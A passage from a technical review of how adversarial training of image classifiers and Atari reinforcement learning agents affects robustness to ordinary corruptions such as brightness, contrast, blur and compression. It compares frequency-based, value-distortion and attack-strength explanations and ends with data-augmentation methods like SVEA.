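| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
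| Average of all corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The losses grow with severity. At the most severe level of contrast change, the standard network classified 85.7 percent of images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 55.3 percent. But training with random noise, which involves no attacker, led to a similar loss under fog and a larger one under contrast changes. So the weakness is not specific to adversarial training.

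Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained the pattern by spatial frequency. Of the waves that make up an image, low-frequency ones change slowly across the picture, like gradual shading, and high-frequency ones carry its fine detail. For each corruption $C$, they took the difference between the corrupted and the clean image and calculated how much of its energy is in high frequencies:

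$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

where the filter $H$ keeps only the high frequencies. This share is relatively large for noise and for many kinds of blur, and small for fog and contrast.

They then measured how sensitive each network is to each frequency, by adding one wave at a time:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave pattern of length 1, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. The error rates for all the waves form a "Fourier heat map". The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and random noise training made networks much more robust at the higher frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. When Yin and colleagues added noise with only the very lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two networks.

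A test without adversarial training also supports this explanation. The team trained a network with a filter in front that removes high frequencies. Compared with a standard network, its accuracy rose from 72.7 to 89.3 percent under Gaussian blur and from 67.7 to 74.5 percent under shot noise, but fell from 90.0 to 81.9 percent under fog and from 82.3 to 69.2 percent under contrast changes. Relying on low frequencies can evidently produce much of the pattern.

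Frequency doesn't explain everything, though. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent.

Brightness is another poor fit, because a nearly uniform change has a very low frequency but barely lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy. That network is 7 points worse than the standard one on brightened images, but it is already 9 points worse on clean ones (87.3 compared with 96.3 percent).

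The measured loss from adversarial training depends heavily on the standard network used for comparison, which also matters for judging the Atari evidence. Yin and colleagues used the same network design as Ford and colleagues, and both teams report 77 percent on contrast for adversarial training. But the standard network scored 82 percent in one paper and 92 percent in the other, so the loss is either 5 points or 15.

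Whether adversarial training appears to improve robustness also depends on the measure. Yin and colleagues report that it gives a higher average accuracy than standard training (81.0 compared with 77.3 percent) but a worse *mean corruption error* (108 compared with 100). This measure divides the network's error rate on each corruption by the standard network's error rate, then averages the ratios. Under brightness changes, the error rate rises from 5.1 to 13.0 percent, a ratio of about 2.6. Under shot noise, it falls from 32.3 to 17.3 percent, a ratio of about 0.5. The brightness result therefore outweighs the shot-noise result in the average, although the change under shot noise affects about twice as many images.

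### How the training radius changes the result

Results on ImageNet seemed to contradict those on CIFAR-10. In *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust against Diverse Image Corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and contrast changes. They noted that this disagrees with the results of Ford and colleagues.

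Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that earlier comparisons had used released networks without adjusting the radius. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, at many radii on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on corrupted images was 74.6 percent with standard training, 82.7 percent with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of one grey level, and 73.8 percent with the usual radius of eight. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.1 to 93.3 percent at the smaller radius.

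They also reported results by corruption for different $\ell_2$ radii. A radius of 0 means standard training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
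| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy across corruptions is highest at a radius of 0.1, which is less than half a grey level per pixel if the change is spread evenly. Accuracy under fog and contrast changes falls from the smallest radius onward, so a smaller radius reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. At large radii, accuracy falls on clean images and under nearly every corruption.

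The gains at small radii are surprising, because most of the corruptions are more than ten times as large as the perturbations in training. Protection against attacks does not extend nearly as far beyond the training radius. Kireev and colleagues suggest that moving the nearest error further away also does so for errors in other directions, which would help against large changes that are not optimised to cause errors.

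They also looked at why training on random noise, which targets the average case directly, did worse than adversarial training in their first comparison. In an image with thousands of pixel values, noise of a fixed strength almost always moves the image about the same distance. A network trained only on noisy images became good at that distance and worse closer to the clean image. Its accuracy on the corrupted images was 80.5 percent, compared with 83.4 percent for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. When half of the training images were clean, noise training reached 85.0 percent, but this comparison favours noise training because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions.

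The radius probably doesn't account for all the disagreement. At a radius of eight grey levels, Ford and colleagues found a gain of almost 5 points and Kireev and colleagues found a loss of about 1, using different networks and training settings. File format also affects results on ImageNet-C. One of Ford and colleagues' networks was 57 percent accurate under severe noise when they added the noise themselves, but only 10 percent on the benchmark's published images, which are JPEG files.

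The gains were also much smaller on larger photographs. Kireev and colleagues trained networks at several radii on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The best $\ell_\infty$ network reached 47.7 percent accuracy on corrupted images and the best $\ell_2$ network 48.4 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for standard training. The 0.2-point gain for the $\ell_\infty$ network could easily be chance. There is thus good evidence that adversarial training at a small radius helps on average on CIFAR-10, but little evidence that it helps on larger images.

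### Replacing pixel distance with perceptual distance

Because a small $\ell_p$ ball excludes even a slight shift, Kireev and colleagues also tried a ball defined by LPIPS, the perceptual distance that Korkmaz used. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss $\ell$ most while the image stays perceptually close to the original:

$$\max_\delta\ \ell(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x, x+\delta) \le \varepsilon.$$

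This is slow to solve, because the distance itself depends on a neural network and there is no simple formula for moving an image back into the ball. Their shortcut is to perturb the activations inside the classifier directly. With a single layer $\phi$, and $h$ for the rest of the network, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\tilde\delta}\ \ell\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

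The shortcut does not require that an actual image produce the perturbed activations, so one gradient step is enough. The full method perturbs several layers at once.

On CIFAR-10-C, this raised average accuracy to 84.1 percent, compared with 83.4 percent for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. On ImageNet-100 it reached 48.8 percent. It also raised the accuracy of AugMix, a data augmentation method that mixes altered copies of each image, from 86.6 to 88.5 percent on CIFAR-10-C, so adversarial training and augmentation can complement each other.

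Training with the perceptual ball still gave only 76.7 percent accuracy under fog and 62.6 percent under contrast changes, slightly below the $\ell_2$ version and well below standard training.

### When the background changes

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a different kind of ordinary change, such as a new background. A classifier may use *core* features, which determine the right answer, and *spurious* features, which only tend to occur with it. In a photo of a camel, the animal's shape is a core feature and the desert behind it is a spurious one. Moayeri and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a classifier rely more on spurious features, which hurts its accuracy when the background changes.

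Their theory concerns linear regression on Gaussian data. If the model has weights $\theta$ and an attacker can change the input by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the expected squared error under attack is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1,$$

with $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The term $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the ordinary squared error. Training against the attacker therefore also makes the weights small, as measured by the norm $q$.

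This can favour spurious features. Suppose, for example, that a spurious feature always equals the core feature in the training data. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each, and its predictions will be the same. Against an $\ell_2$ attacker, $q$ is 2, and splitting the weight reduces the norm from 1 to 0.71, so training pushes the model towards the split. Against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, $q$ is 1, and the norm is 1 either way. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives the same predictions with a norm of ⅓. Training against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker therefore favours spurious features only when they are larger in scale than the core features.

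To test this on real networks, Moayeri and colleagues compared standard ResNets with 20 adversarially trained ones, which covered two network sizes, two norms ($\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$) and five radii for each norm. On ImageNet-C, accuracy was a roughly constant fraction of accuracy on clean images, regardless of training. Adversarial training therefore caused little loss under common corruptions as a group beyond the loss on clean images. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions, the fraction was lower for adversarially trained networks.

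Moayeri and colleagues attribute the ObjectNet result to spurious features. But ObjectNet's photographs also show objects from new angles, which changes how the objects themselves look, so the background may be only part of the reason.

A cleaner test used objects pasted onto new backgrounds, either from the same class or from a random one. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks lost more accuracy than the standard networks when the background no longer matched, but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks did. This is fairly strong evidence that $\ell_2$ training makes networks rely more on backgrounds, but weak evidence that $\ell_\infty$ training, the kind SA-DDQN and RADIAL use, does the same.

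The main comparisons above date from 2019 to 2022 and use convolutional networks of moderate size, so newer classifiers may behave differently. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports that its method beats other adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10-C at every severity, but the comparison includes only adversarially trained networks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) notes that features an attacker can easily change are not necessarily fragile under other changes. A network that stops using such features could therefore lose useful information without becoming more robust to blur or noise.

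### What carries over to agents

If agents behaved like CIFAR-10 classifiers, adversarial training would help under compression and many kinds of blur, hurt under contrast changes and make little difference under brightness changes, apart from any loss on clean frames. Korkmaz's results fit this only in part. SA-DDQN did better than standard training under blur, and she reports that adversarial training did worse under contrast changes. But she reports that it also did worse under compression and brightness changes.

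The results for classifiers and reinforcement learning agents differ most on brightness. The distances Kireev and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10-C correspond to brightness changes of about 10 grey levels per pixel at the lowest severity and 60 at the highest. An adversarially trained classifier performed almost as well on these images as on clean ones, while the performance of Korkmaz's adversarially trained agent collapsed at offsets between 3 and 20.

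The training images may be part of the reason. Photographs vary in lighting, so a classifier has to learn to cope with different brightness levels, whereas the colours in an Atari game hardly change. But this can't be the whole reason, because Korkmaz's standard agent presumably also trained on frames with little variation and still coped with an offset of 20.

Atari frames may resemble MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, more than they resemble photographs. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on MNIST cut accuracy from 81.4 to 27.5 percent under noise that blackens random pixels, and from 96.9 to 78.2 percent under Gaussian noise. The network had apparently learned to compare pixels with a threshold, which cancels small changes but can fail when a large change moves a pixel across the threshold. Thresholding could also work in Pong, which has bright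 objects on a plain background. Nobody seems to have checked whether SA-DDQN learns to do this, and it would probably be less useful there because the training radius is only one grey level.

The frequency results may not carry over directly either. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on its training data, training method and architecture. A classifier can often do without fine detail, but an agent playing Pong would lose if it ignored the ball, which is only a few pixels wide.

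Training also works differently. A classifier learns from fixed labels, while a DQN helps produce its own targets and training frames. If adversarial training distorts the DQN's value estimates, the errors can affect later targets and training frames, so the harm could be greater than in a classifier. Starting from a trained standard agent, as RADIAL does, might limit this harm, but the classifier experiments can't show by how much.

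Finally, an agent makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a task requires ten correct decisions in sequence, and the agent's accuracy matches the classifiers' accuracy under fog. If errors are independent, an agent with 90.4 percent accuracy succeeds 36 percent of the time, and one with 72.7 percent accuracy succeeds only 4 percent of the time. A drop in accuracy that is moderate for a classifier could therefore make an agent fail almost every time. Errors can also matter less for an agent than for a classifier, because an agent that moves its paddle the wrong way often has time to correct the mistake on the next frame. A constant brightness change makes correction less likely, since it also affects the next frame and may well cause the same mistake.

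## Why might training against worst-case changes weaken an agent elsewhere?

Three explanations have some support. Adversarial training may shift an agent's sensitivity from fine detail to broad patterns such as overall brightness. This explanation fits the brightness collapse best, but it doesn't fit the compression results. Training may also distort the values the agent assigns to actions it doesn't choose. The evidence for this is more direct, but it comes from a paper that didn't test image corruptions. Finally, training may prepare the agent for only one strength of attack.

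### From fine detail to broad patterns

Adversarial training could make a network more robust to attacks but less robust to brightness changes. For example, a linear unit might output a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of +1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern. An attacker who can change each pixel by one grey level can move the output by $n$, while brightening the whole image has no effect because the changes cancel. If training replaces these weights with 0.1 on every pixel, the attacker can move the output by only $0.1n$, but brightening the image by 10 grey levels moves it by $n$.

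The chessboard has the highest possible spatial frequency and the uniform weights have the lowest. Yin and colleagues found a milder shift of this kind in classifiers. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) looked for such a shift in Atari agents by comparing SA-DDQN with standard double Q-learning in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway.

She used the Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's preferred action, and required every pixel to change by less than 1/255. She then split each perturbation into waves with a Fourier transform $F$ and added up the energy at each frequency:

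$$\mathcal E(f) = \sum_{\max(|u|,|v|)=f} |F_{uv}|^2.$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the number of times a wave repeats across the width and height of the frame. A uniform change has $f = 0$, and in an 84×84 frame a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next has $f = 42$. In all three games, the average energy was more concentrated at low frequencies for SA-DDQN than for the standard agent. Korkmaz suggested that adversarially trained agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

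This result could occur even if SA-DDQN became no more sensitive to them in absolute terms. In the linear example, the standard network's weights could have combined the chessboard with a small uniform weight of 0.1. If training removed only the chessboard, the smallest successful perturbation would change from a fine pattern to a uniform one, but the network's response to brightness would stay the same. To tell these cases apart, one would have to add waves of a fixed strength to the frames and measure the response, as Yin and colleagues did for classifiers.

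A uniform brightness change is also an extreme case because it is only one of 7,056 waves, the one at $f = 0$. Energy could move from $f = 30$ to $f = 10$ without making the agent more sensitive at $f = 0$.

The two sets of perturbations may also come from different kinds of frames. With changes of at most one grey level, an attacker can alter a standard agent's action on most frames, but can alter SA-DDQN's on only some, perhaps those where two actions are almost tied. Korkmaz notes that the attack overcame SA-DDQN's certified defence inside its certified radius, but no attack within that radius can change a certified action. Zhang and colleagues' best SA-DDQN agent had certificates for all its actions in Freeway, so Korkmaz must have attacked a different Freeway agent or found frames without a certificate.

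If the shift is real, SA-DDQN should do worse than standard training when brightness or contrast changes, and better under noise, blur and compression. Korkmaz's 2023 results for brightness and contrast fit these predictions, as does SA-DDQN's good score under blur in BankHeist. Its small losses under Gaussian noise at least don't contradict them.

Compression doesn't fit the frequency explanation. Like blur, it mainly removes high frequencies, yet SA-DDQN collapsed under compression in BankHeist, and in the 2023 figure the adversarially trained agent does worse under compression than the standard one. The explanation may still hold, because compression also adds ringing and block edges, while a median filter mostly just removes detail. But RADIAL collapsed under the same blur that SA-DDQN survived, so either its sensitivity didn't shift in the same way or frequency isn't the main factor.

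### Which pixels the agents depend on

Korkmaz also measured sensitivity pixel by pixel. She set one pixel at a time to zero and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed. If it did, she recorded how much worse the new action was according to the agent's own values for the clean frame:

$$\mathcal K(i,j) = Q(s,a^*) - Q\big(s,\ \arg\max_a Q(Z_{i,j}(s),a)\big),$$

where $Z_{i,j}(s)$ is the frame with pixel $(i,j)$ set to zero. Added up over many frames, this gives a map of the pixels that matter.

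She measured how concentrated a map is by dividing its $\ell_1$ norm by its $\ell_2$ norm. If $k$ pixels matter equally and the rest not at all, this ratio is $\sqrt k$, so squaring it gives a rough estimate of the number of important pixels. The last two columns below show these estimates, calculated from her ratios.

| Game | Ratio, standard | Ratio, SA-DDQN | Pixels, standard | Pixels, SA-DDQN |
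|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 2,480 | 4 |

So SA-DDQN's decisions depend on far fewer individual pixels. A second kind of map, based on how much the softmax of the action values changes, showed little difference between the agents. Its ratios were all close to 84, the value for a frame in which every pixel matters equally.

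Adversarial training also changed where the sensitive pixels were. In Freeway, the standard agent's sensitive pixels were in the part of the frame where the agent moves, while SA-DDQN's formed a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesised from this that adversarial training separates an agent's weak points from the features it needs to play well. RoadRunner doesn't support this very well, because the standard agent's sensitive pixels were in an area the agent can't enter. In BankHeist, the two agents had similar patches of sensitive pixels in slightly different places, and the standard agent's patch covered the fuel gauge.

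These maps are good evidence that adversarial training changes what an agent depends on, but weak evidence about which corruptions will hurt it. We can't use them to test the frequency explanation, because a change to a single pixel contains all frequencies in equal amounts. They also don't predict the effect of brightness, because many pixels that are harmless one at a time can change the action when they all get brighter together, as the uniform weights in the linear example show.

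### Distorted values for the other actions

A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, so errors in its other estimates don't affect its score on clean frames as long as the top action stays the same. These errors matter when a corruption makes the agent choose a different action. Korkmaz (2026) argues in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial training causes such errors. She uses "counterfactuality" to mean an agent's ability to value actions it doesn't take, which she compares to brain-imaging results on how people value the options they reject.

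Her first theorem is about functions that are linear in the state. It uses two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, a distance of 1 apart. With a perturbation radius of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true values are:

| | Action $a_1$ | Action $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| State $s_1$ | 0.01 | 0 |
| State $s_2$ | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Let $\xi$ be the share of the way from $s_1$ to $s_2$. A linear function that is right at both ends must give the values

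$$Q(\xi,a_1) = 0.01 + 0.79\,\xi, \qquad Q(\xi,a_2) = \xi$$

in between. They are equal at $\xi = 0.01/0.21 \approx 0.048$, or $\varepsilon/(2+\varepsilon)$ in general. The best action therefore changes about 0.048 of the way to $s_2$, which is inside the radius of 0.1. An accurate linear function can't be stable here.

Korkmaz then gives a stable function that assigns 0.8 to $a_1$ and 0.7 to $a_2$ in state $s_1$. If the values in $s_2$ stay as they were, the value of $a_2$ does not reach that of $a_1$ until a third of the way from $s_1$ to $s_2$. The ranking in $s_1$ is still correct, but the value of $a_1$ is 80 times too high ($8/\varepsilon$ in general).

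The factor of 80 is specific to the chosen example, and a much smaller error would be enough for stability. Raising the value of $a_1$ in $s_1$ from 0.01 to about 0.022, an overestimate by a factor of 2.2, moves the crossing point out to 0.1. Alternatively, the function could keep the correct value for $a_1$ and lower the value of $a_2$ from 0 to about −0.013, with no overestimate. The example proves that a linear function sometimes has to be wrong to be stable, but not that the error has to be large or an overestimate.

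The conflict also depends on the function being linear. A curved function could match all four true values and still keep the same best action within 0.1 of each state. Deep networks can represent such functions, though training may not find one. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the proof by Li and colleagues that, under their consistency assumption, the best policy is already robust.

### How the penalty can reorder actions

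A second theorem in the same paper concerns the SA-DDQN penalty itself. It uses a two-state game in which every action leads to the other state. In each state, the best action is worth 1, the second-best is worth $\delta$, and the worst is worth $\eta$, which is slightly less than $\delta$. The values are again linear.

Suppose that $\delta = 0.20$, $\eta = 0.19$, the discount factor is 0.99 and the radius is 0.1, and that training changes the weights so that the estimates become 1.04 for the best action, 0.192 for the second-best and 0.198 for the worst. The estimate for the best action is now 4 percent too high, and the other two actions are ranked in the wrong order. The ordinary temporal-difference loss rises from 0 with the true values to about 0.001. But the penalty falls by about 0.073, so the total loss is lower with the wrong values than with the true ones.

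This happens because the penalty depends only on how much the best action's value exceeds the next-highest value under attack. Raising the first value or lowering the second widens that gap. Korkmaz proves that there is a game in which this happens, and that the overestimate in it can be any factor $1+\lambda$ with $\lambda$ below 1/4, provided that the values of the two lower actions are close enough. She doesn't prove that SA-DDQN makes such errors in every game, or in Atari.

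Her version of the penalty also omits the floor at $-c$ that Zhang and colleagues included. With the true values in the example above, the best action leads by about 0.66 under the worst attack. If $c$ were 0.5, the penalty would already be at its floor and distorting the agent's values would not lower it further, whereas with $c = 1$ it still would. The size of the distortion should therefore depend on how large $c$ is relative to the natural differences between action values. Oikarinen and colleagues made a similar criticism of SA-DDQN's fixed margin.

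### What happens when the agent takes its second choice

To test this in Atari games, Korkmaz ranked the actions in each state by the trained agent's estimates of their values. She then made the agent take its second-best action, or in another test its worst, in a randomly chosen fraction $\Omega$ of states. She calculated the performance drop $P(\Omega)$ in the same way as impact. The table gives the area under the $P(\Omega)$ curve as $\Omega$ goes from 0 to 1.

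| Game | Action taken instead | Adversarial training | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Second-best | 0.449 | 0.191 |
| BankHeist | Worst | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | Second-best | 0.414 | 0.247 |
| RoadRunner | Worst | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | Second-best | 0.351 | 0.302 |
| Freeway | Worst | 0.241 | 0.311 |

If an agent ranks its actions correctly, taking the action it rates lowest should do more damage than taking the one it rates second. This clearly holds for agents with standard training in BankHeist and RoadRunner. In Freeway the two areas are 0.302 and 0.311, a difference no larger than the standard errors. With adversarial training, in all three games, the action the agent rates lowest does less damage than the one it rates second.

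The table doesn't name the adversarial training method, but it is probably SA-DDQN, because Korkmaz plots the CAR-DQN results separately and covers RADIAL in the supplement. She reports the same pattern for all three methods. In RoadRunner, taking the second-best action caused what she calls a dramatic loss for the RADIAL agent but had a fairly mild effect on the standard agent.

These differences are large compared with the reported standard errors, which are at most 0.04. They are fairly good evidence that adversarially trained agents rank their lower-ranked actions badly, but the area is an imprecise measure of this. $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ once and the preferred action from then on, so it doesn't describe what happens when $\Omega$ is close to 1 and the agent hardly ever takes its preferred action. The left end of each curve, where replacements are rare, is the better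 test.

Korkmaz describes the values of the other actions as random. Random values would make the second-best and worst actions about equally harmful to take, so a reversal in all three games seems to need another cause. The penalty theorem explains part of the reversal, since the penalty lowers the value of whichever action is closest to the top one. However, it stops lowering that value once another action becomes the closest, which should produce near-ties more often than a clear reversal. The theorem also covers only the SA-DDQN penalty. CAR-DQN has no term that rewards a larger gap between the top action and the others, so something else must cause the pattern there.

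The evidence for overestimation is weaker. Korkmaz shows that adversarially trained agents give their best action a higher value than standard agents do, although both get similar scores. But showing that the higher values are too high would require comparing them with the discounted rewards the agents go on to collect.

Earlier researchers had proposed reducing overestimation by widening the *action gap*, the difference between the values of the best and second-best actions. Her results suggest that this works only up to a point, beyond which widening the gap makes the agent rank the other actions incorrectly.

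### Would distorted values explain the corruption results?

If this explanation is right, an adversarially trained agent should lose more points each time a corruption changes its action, because its second-best action is poor. A moderate disturbance could then lower its score much more. The same idea might help explain why a standard agent lost almost nothing at brightness offsets up to 20, since some of its actions may have changed to others nearly as good.

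Distorted values alone, though, don't predict which corruptions will change the agent's actions. SA-DDQN had the same distorted values when it withstood blur in BankHeist and when it collapsed under compression. So distorted values can at most make the damage worse once something else has changed the action. A wider action gap should even make such changes less frequent. Korkmaz tested no image corruptions in this paper, so it doesn't show which effect is larger.

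### Training at one attack strength

The remaining explanation is that agents specialise in the strength of attack they faced during training. The evidence comes from *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026), in an experiment that used the simulated robot HalfCheetah and no images.

They took a standard SAC agent trained for 20 million steps and trained it for another 30 million under attack. The attack changes the observation by a vector of $\ell_2$ length $\eta$, in the direction that most lowers the agent's own estimate of its return. They trained some agents at a constant $\eta$ and others at an $\eta$ drawn uniformly from a range. They then tested the agents at $\eta$ values of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, with three training runs per setting and 20 episodes per test.

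Agents trained against attacks of constant strength became what Schott and colleagues call "specialized". Each did well at the strength it was trained on, but its robustness carried over poorly to much weaker or much stronger attacks. Agents trained at varying strengths did well over a wider range. The paper shows the returns only as curves, so the size of these differences is hard to give exactly.

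The team's own method adjusts the strength to the situation. It starts from the observation that a robot on open ground can recover from a strong disturbance, while one on a narrow bridge can't. An attack is *$\alpha$-reward-preserving* if the best response to it still achieves

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

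If the best possible return is 1,000 without an attack and 200 under the worst one, $\alpha = 0.6$ requires that a return of 680 remain achievable. During training, a network estimates the return at 40 candidate attack strengths, and the largest strength that meets this condition becomes the limit. The actual strength is then drawn from an exponential distribution, with a 99 percent chance of falling below the limit.

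In a small grid world without such a condition, standard robust planning against a large set of possible disturbances produced a policy that avoided the path to the goal altogether. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the policy reached the goal. The failure in the first case differs from the brightness collapse because the agent becomes too cautious, expecting disturbances that make the task nearly hopeless.

On HalfCheetah, values of $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. In the main comparison, the agent with $\alpha = 0.6$ beat the others at every attack strength above zero and also kept a better return without an attack. In the appendix, which adds two other kinds of attack, agents trained for one particular strength sometimes did slightly better than this agent at that strength.

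It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from adapting to the situation. Under the exponential distribution, the average attack strength is about a fifth of the chosen limit, so the agent trains mostly on weak attacks with an occasional strong one. Agents trained at evenly drawn strengths faced attacks that averaged half their maximum strength. A fixed exponential distribution would be a fairer comparison.

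### Does specialisation fit the Atari results?

If specialisation caused the Atari results, SA-DDQN should do well against changes up to about its training radius of 1/255 and fail at some point beyond it. Its scores under attack in Pong follow this pattern, and the collapse under brightness changes also happened beyond the radius.

But this explains only why SA-DDQN's protection has a limit, not why it did *worse* than a standard agent without it. Blurring with a 5×5 median filter can also change single pixels by far more than one grey level, yet SA-DDQN was almost unaffected by it in BankHeist, so strength alone evidently doesn't determine which changes are harmful.

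A difference in training methods also weakens the comparison. The attack on HalfCheetah always had the full length $\eta$, and the robot had to act on the perturbed observations. SA-DDQN plays from clean frames during training, and its penalty covers every change up to the radius, including tiny ones. There is therefore little reason to expect it to get worse at strengths below the radius. Its score losses on clean frames are mostly small, which is consistent with this.

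Specialisation also seems to occur without worst-case training. Schott and colleagues trained agents on disturbances in random directions and report the same tendencies. Kireev and colleagues found something similar in classifiers, where a network trained only on noisy images did worse on images closer to the clean original. If specialisation comes from training at a constant strength, an agent trained on random noise of constant strength should also specialise.

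### An experiment that could separate the explanations

One experiment could test all three explanations. It would compare standard agents with matched SA-DDQN agents trained at radii of 1, 3 and 5 grey levels. Every frame would have a single wave added to it, at several strengths and at frequencies ranging from a uniform brightness change to a pattern that alternates between neighbouring pixels. Waves of equal $\ell_2$ length have peaks that differ by a factor of at most about 1.4, so the experiment could vary frequency while keeping strength nearly constant by either measure.

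For each wave, the experimenters would record how often the agent's action differs from its choice on the clean version of the same frame, and how many points the agent loses. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | How often SA-DDQN's action changes | Points lost per changed action | Effect of a larger training radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to broad patterns | More often than with standard training at low frequencies, less often at high ones | About the same as with standard training | A stronger shift to low frequencies |
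| Distorted values | No particular frequency pattern | More than with standard training, at every frequency | Probably more distortion |
| Specialisation in one strength | More often once the wave is well beyond the training radius | About the same as with standard training | The agent fails only at greater strengths |

The brightness test alone would help distinguish these explanations. If performance collapses at larger brightness offsets as the training radius grows, that would point to specialisation, whereas a collapse at the same or smaller offsets would point to a shift to low frequencies.

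Experimenters could also test the distorted values directly. Whenever a corruption changes SA-DDQN's action, they could replace the new action with the best alternative according to a standard agent that sees the clean frame. If this restores much of the lost score, SA-DDQN's poor ranking of its other actions causes much of the damage. If the score stays low, the main problem is that the corruption changes the action at all. Both explanations can be true, for example if a brighter image changes SA-DDQN's action more often and each change loses more points. Recording changed actions and lost points separately would show how much each contributes.

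## Can one agent be trained to withstand both?

It seems possible to train one agent to withstand both random noise and attacks. In Pong, agents with a built-in limit on how quickly the network's output can change withstood more of both than standard agents did, and they kept almost their full clean score. It is still unclear whether one agent can withstand both attacks and changes in blur, compression and brightness. The studies of the main alternatives to adversarial training, published from 2021 to 2024, test agents on attacks or on realistic visual changes, but not on both. Newer studies may have tested both, but the main Atari comparison in the 2025 extension of CAR-DQN covers only attacks.

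### Training on randomly altered images

Data augmentation prepares an agent for image changes by including such changes in training. Among early methods, RAD crops each image at random and DrQ shifts it slightly. These mild changes help agents learn from less experience. Stronger changes, such as random recolouring, often slow learning and sometimes prevent the value estimates from converging.

Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, trace this instability to two problems. The first is that earlier methods also altered the next frame, from which Q-learning computes its target. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 10 on the clean frame, 8 under one recolouring and 12 under another. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same experience then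 gives a target of 7.92 under the first recolouring and 11.88 under the second. A classifier avoids this problem because its labels are fixed.

Second, the altered frames can dominate the updates, which makes the value estimates worse on clean frames too. These errors then carry into later training targets.

Hansen and colleagues' method, SVEA, computes the target $y$ from clean frames only and fits both the clean frame $s$ and an altered copy $s_{\text{aug}}$ to it:

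$$\tfrac12\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - y\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(Q_\theta(s_{\text{aug}},a) - y\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{target}}(s',a').$$

DrQ can also make its targets more stable by averaging over several altered copies, but with this averaging it needed about six times as much computing time to learn as efficiently as SVEA.

The SVEA loss closely resembles the CAR-DQN loss, except that CAR-DQN searches for the worst change within a tiny radius, while SVEA picks a much larger change at random. A single loss could include both kinds of altered frame, so combining them is a natural way to try to train an agent that withstands both adversarial attacks and ordinary corruptions.

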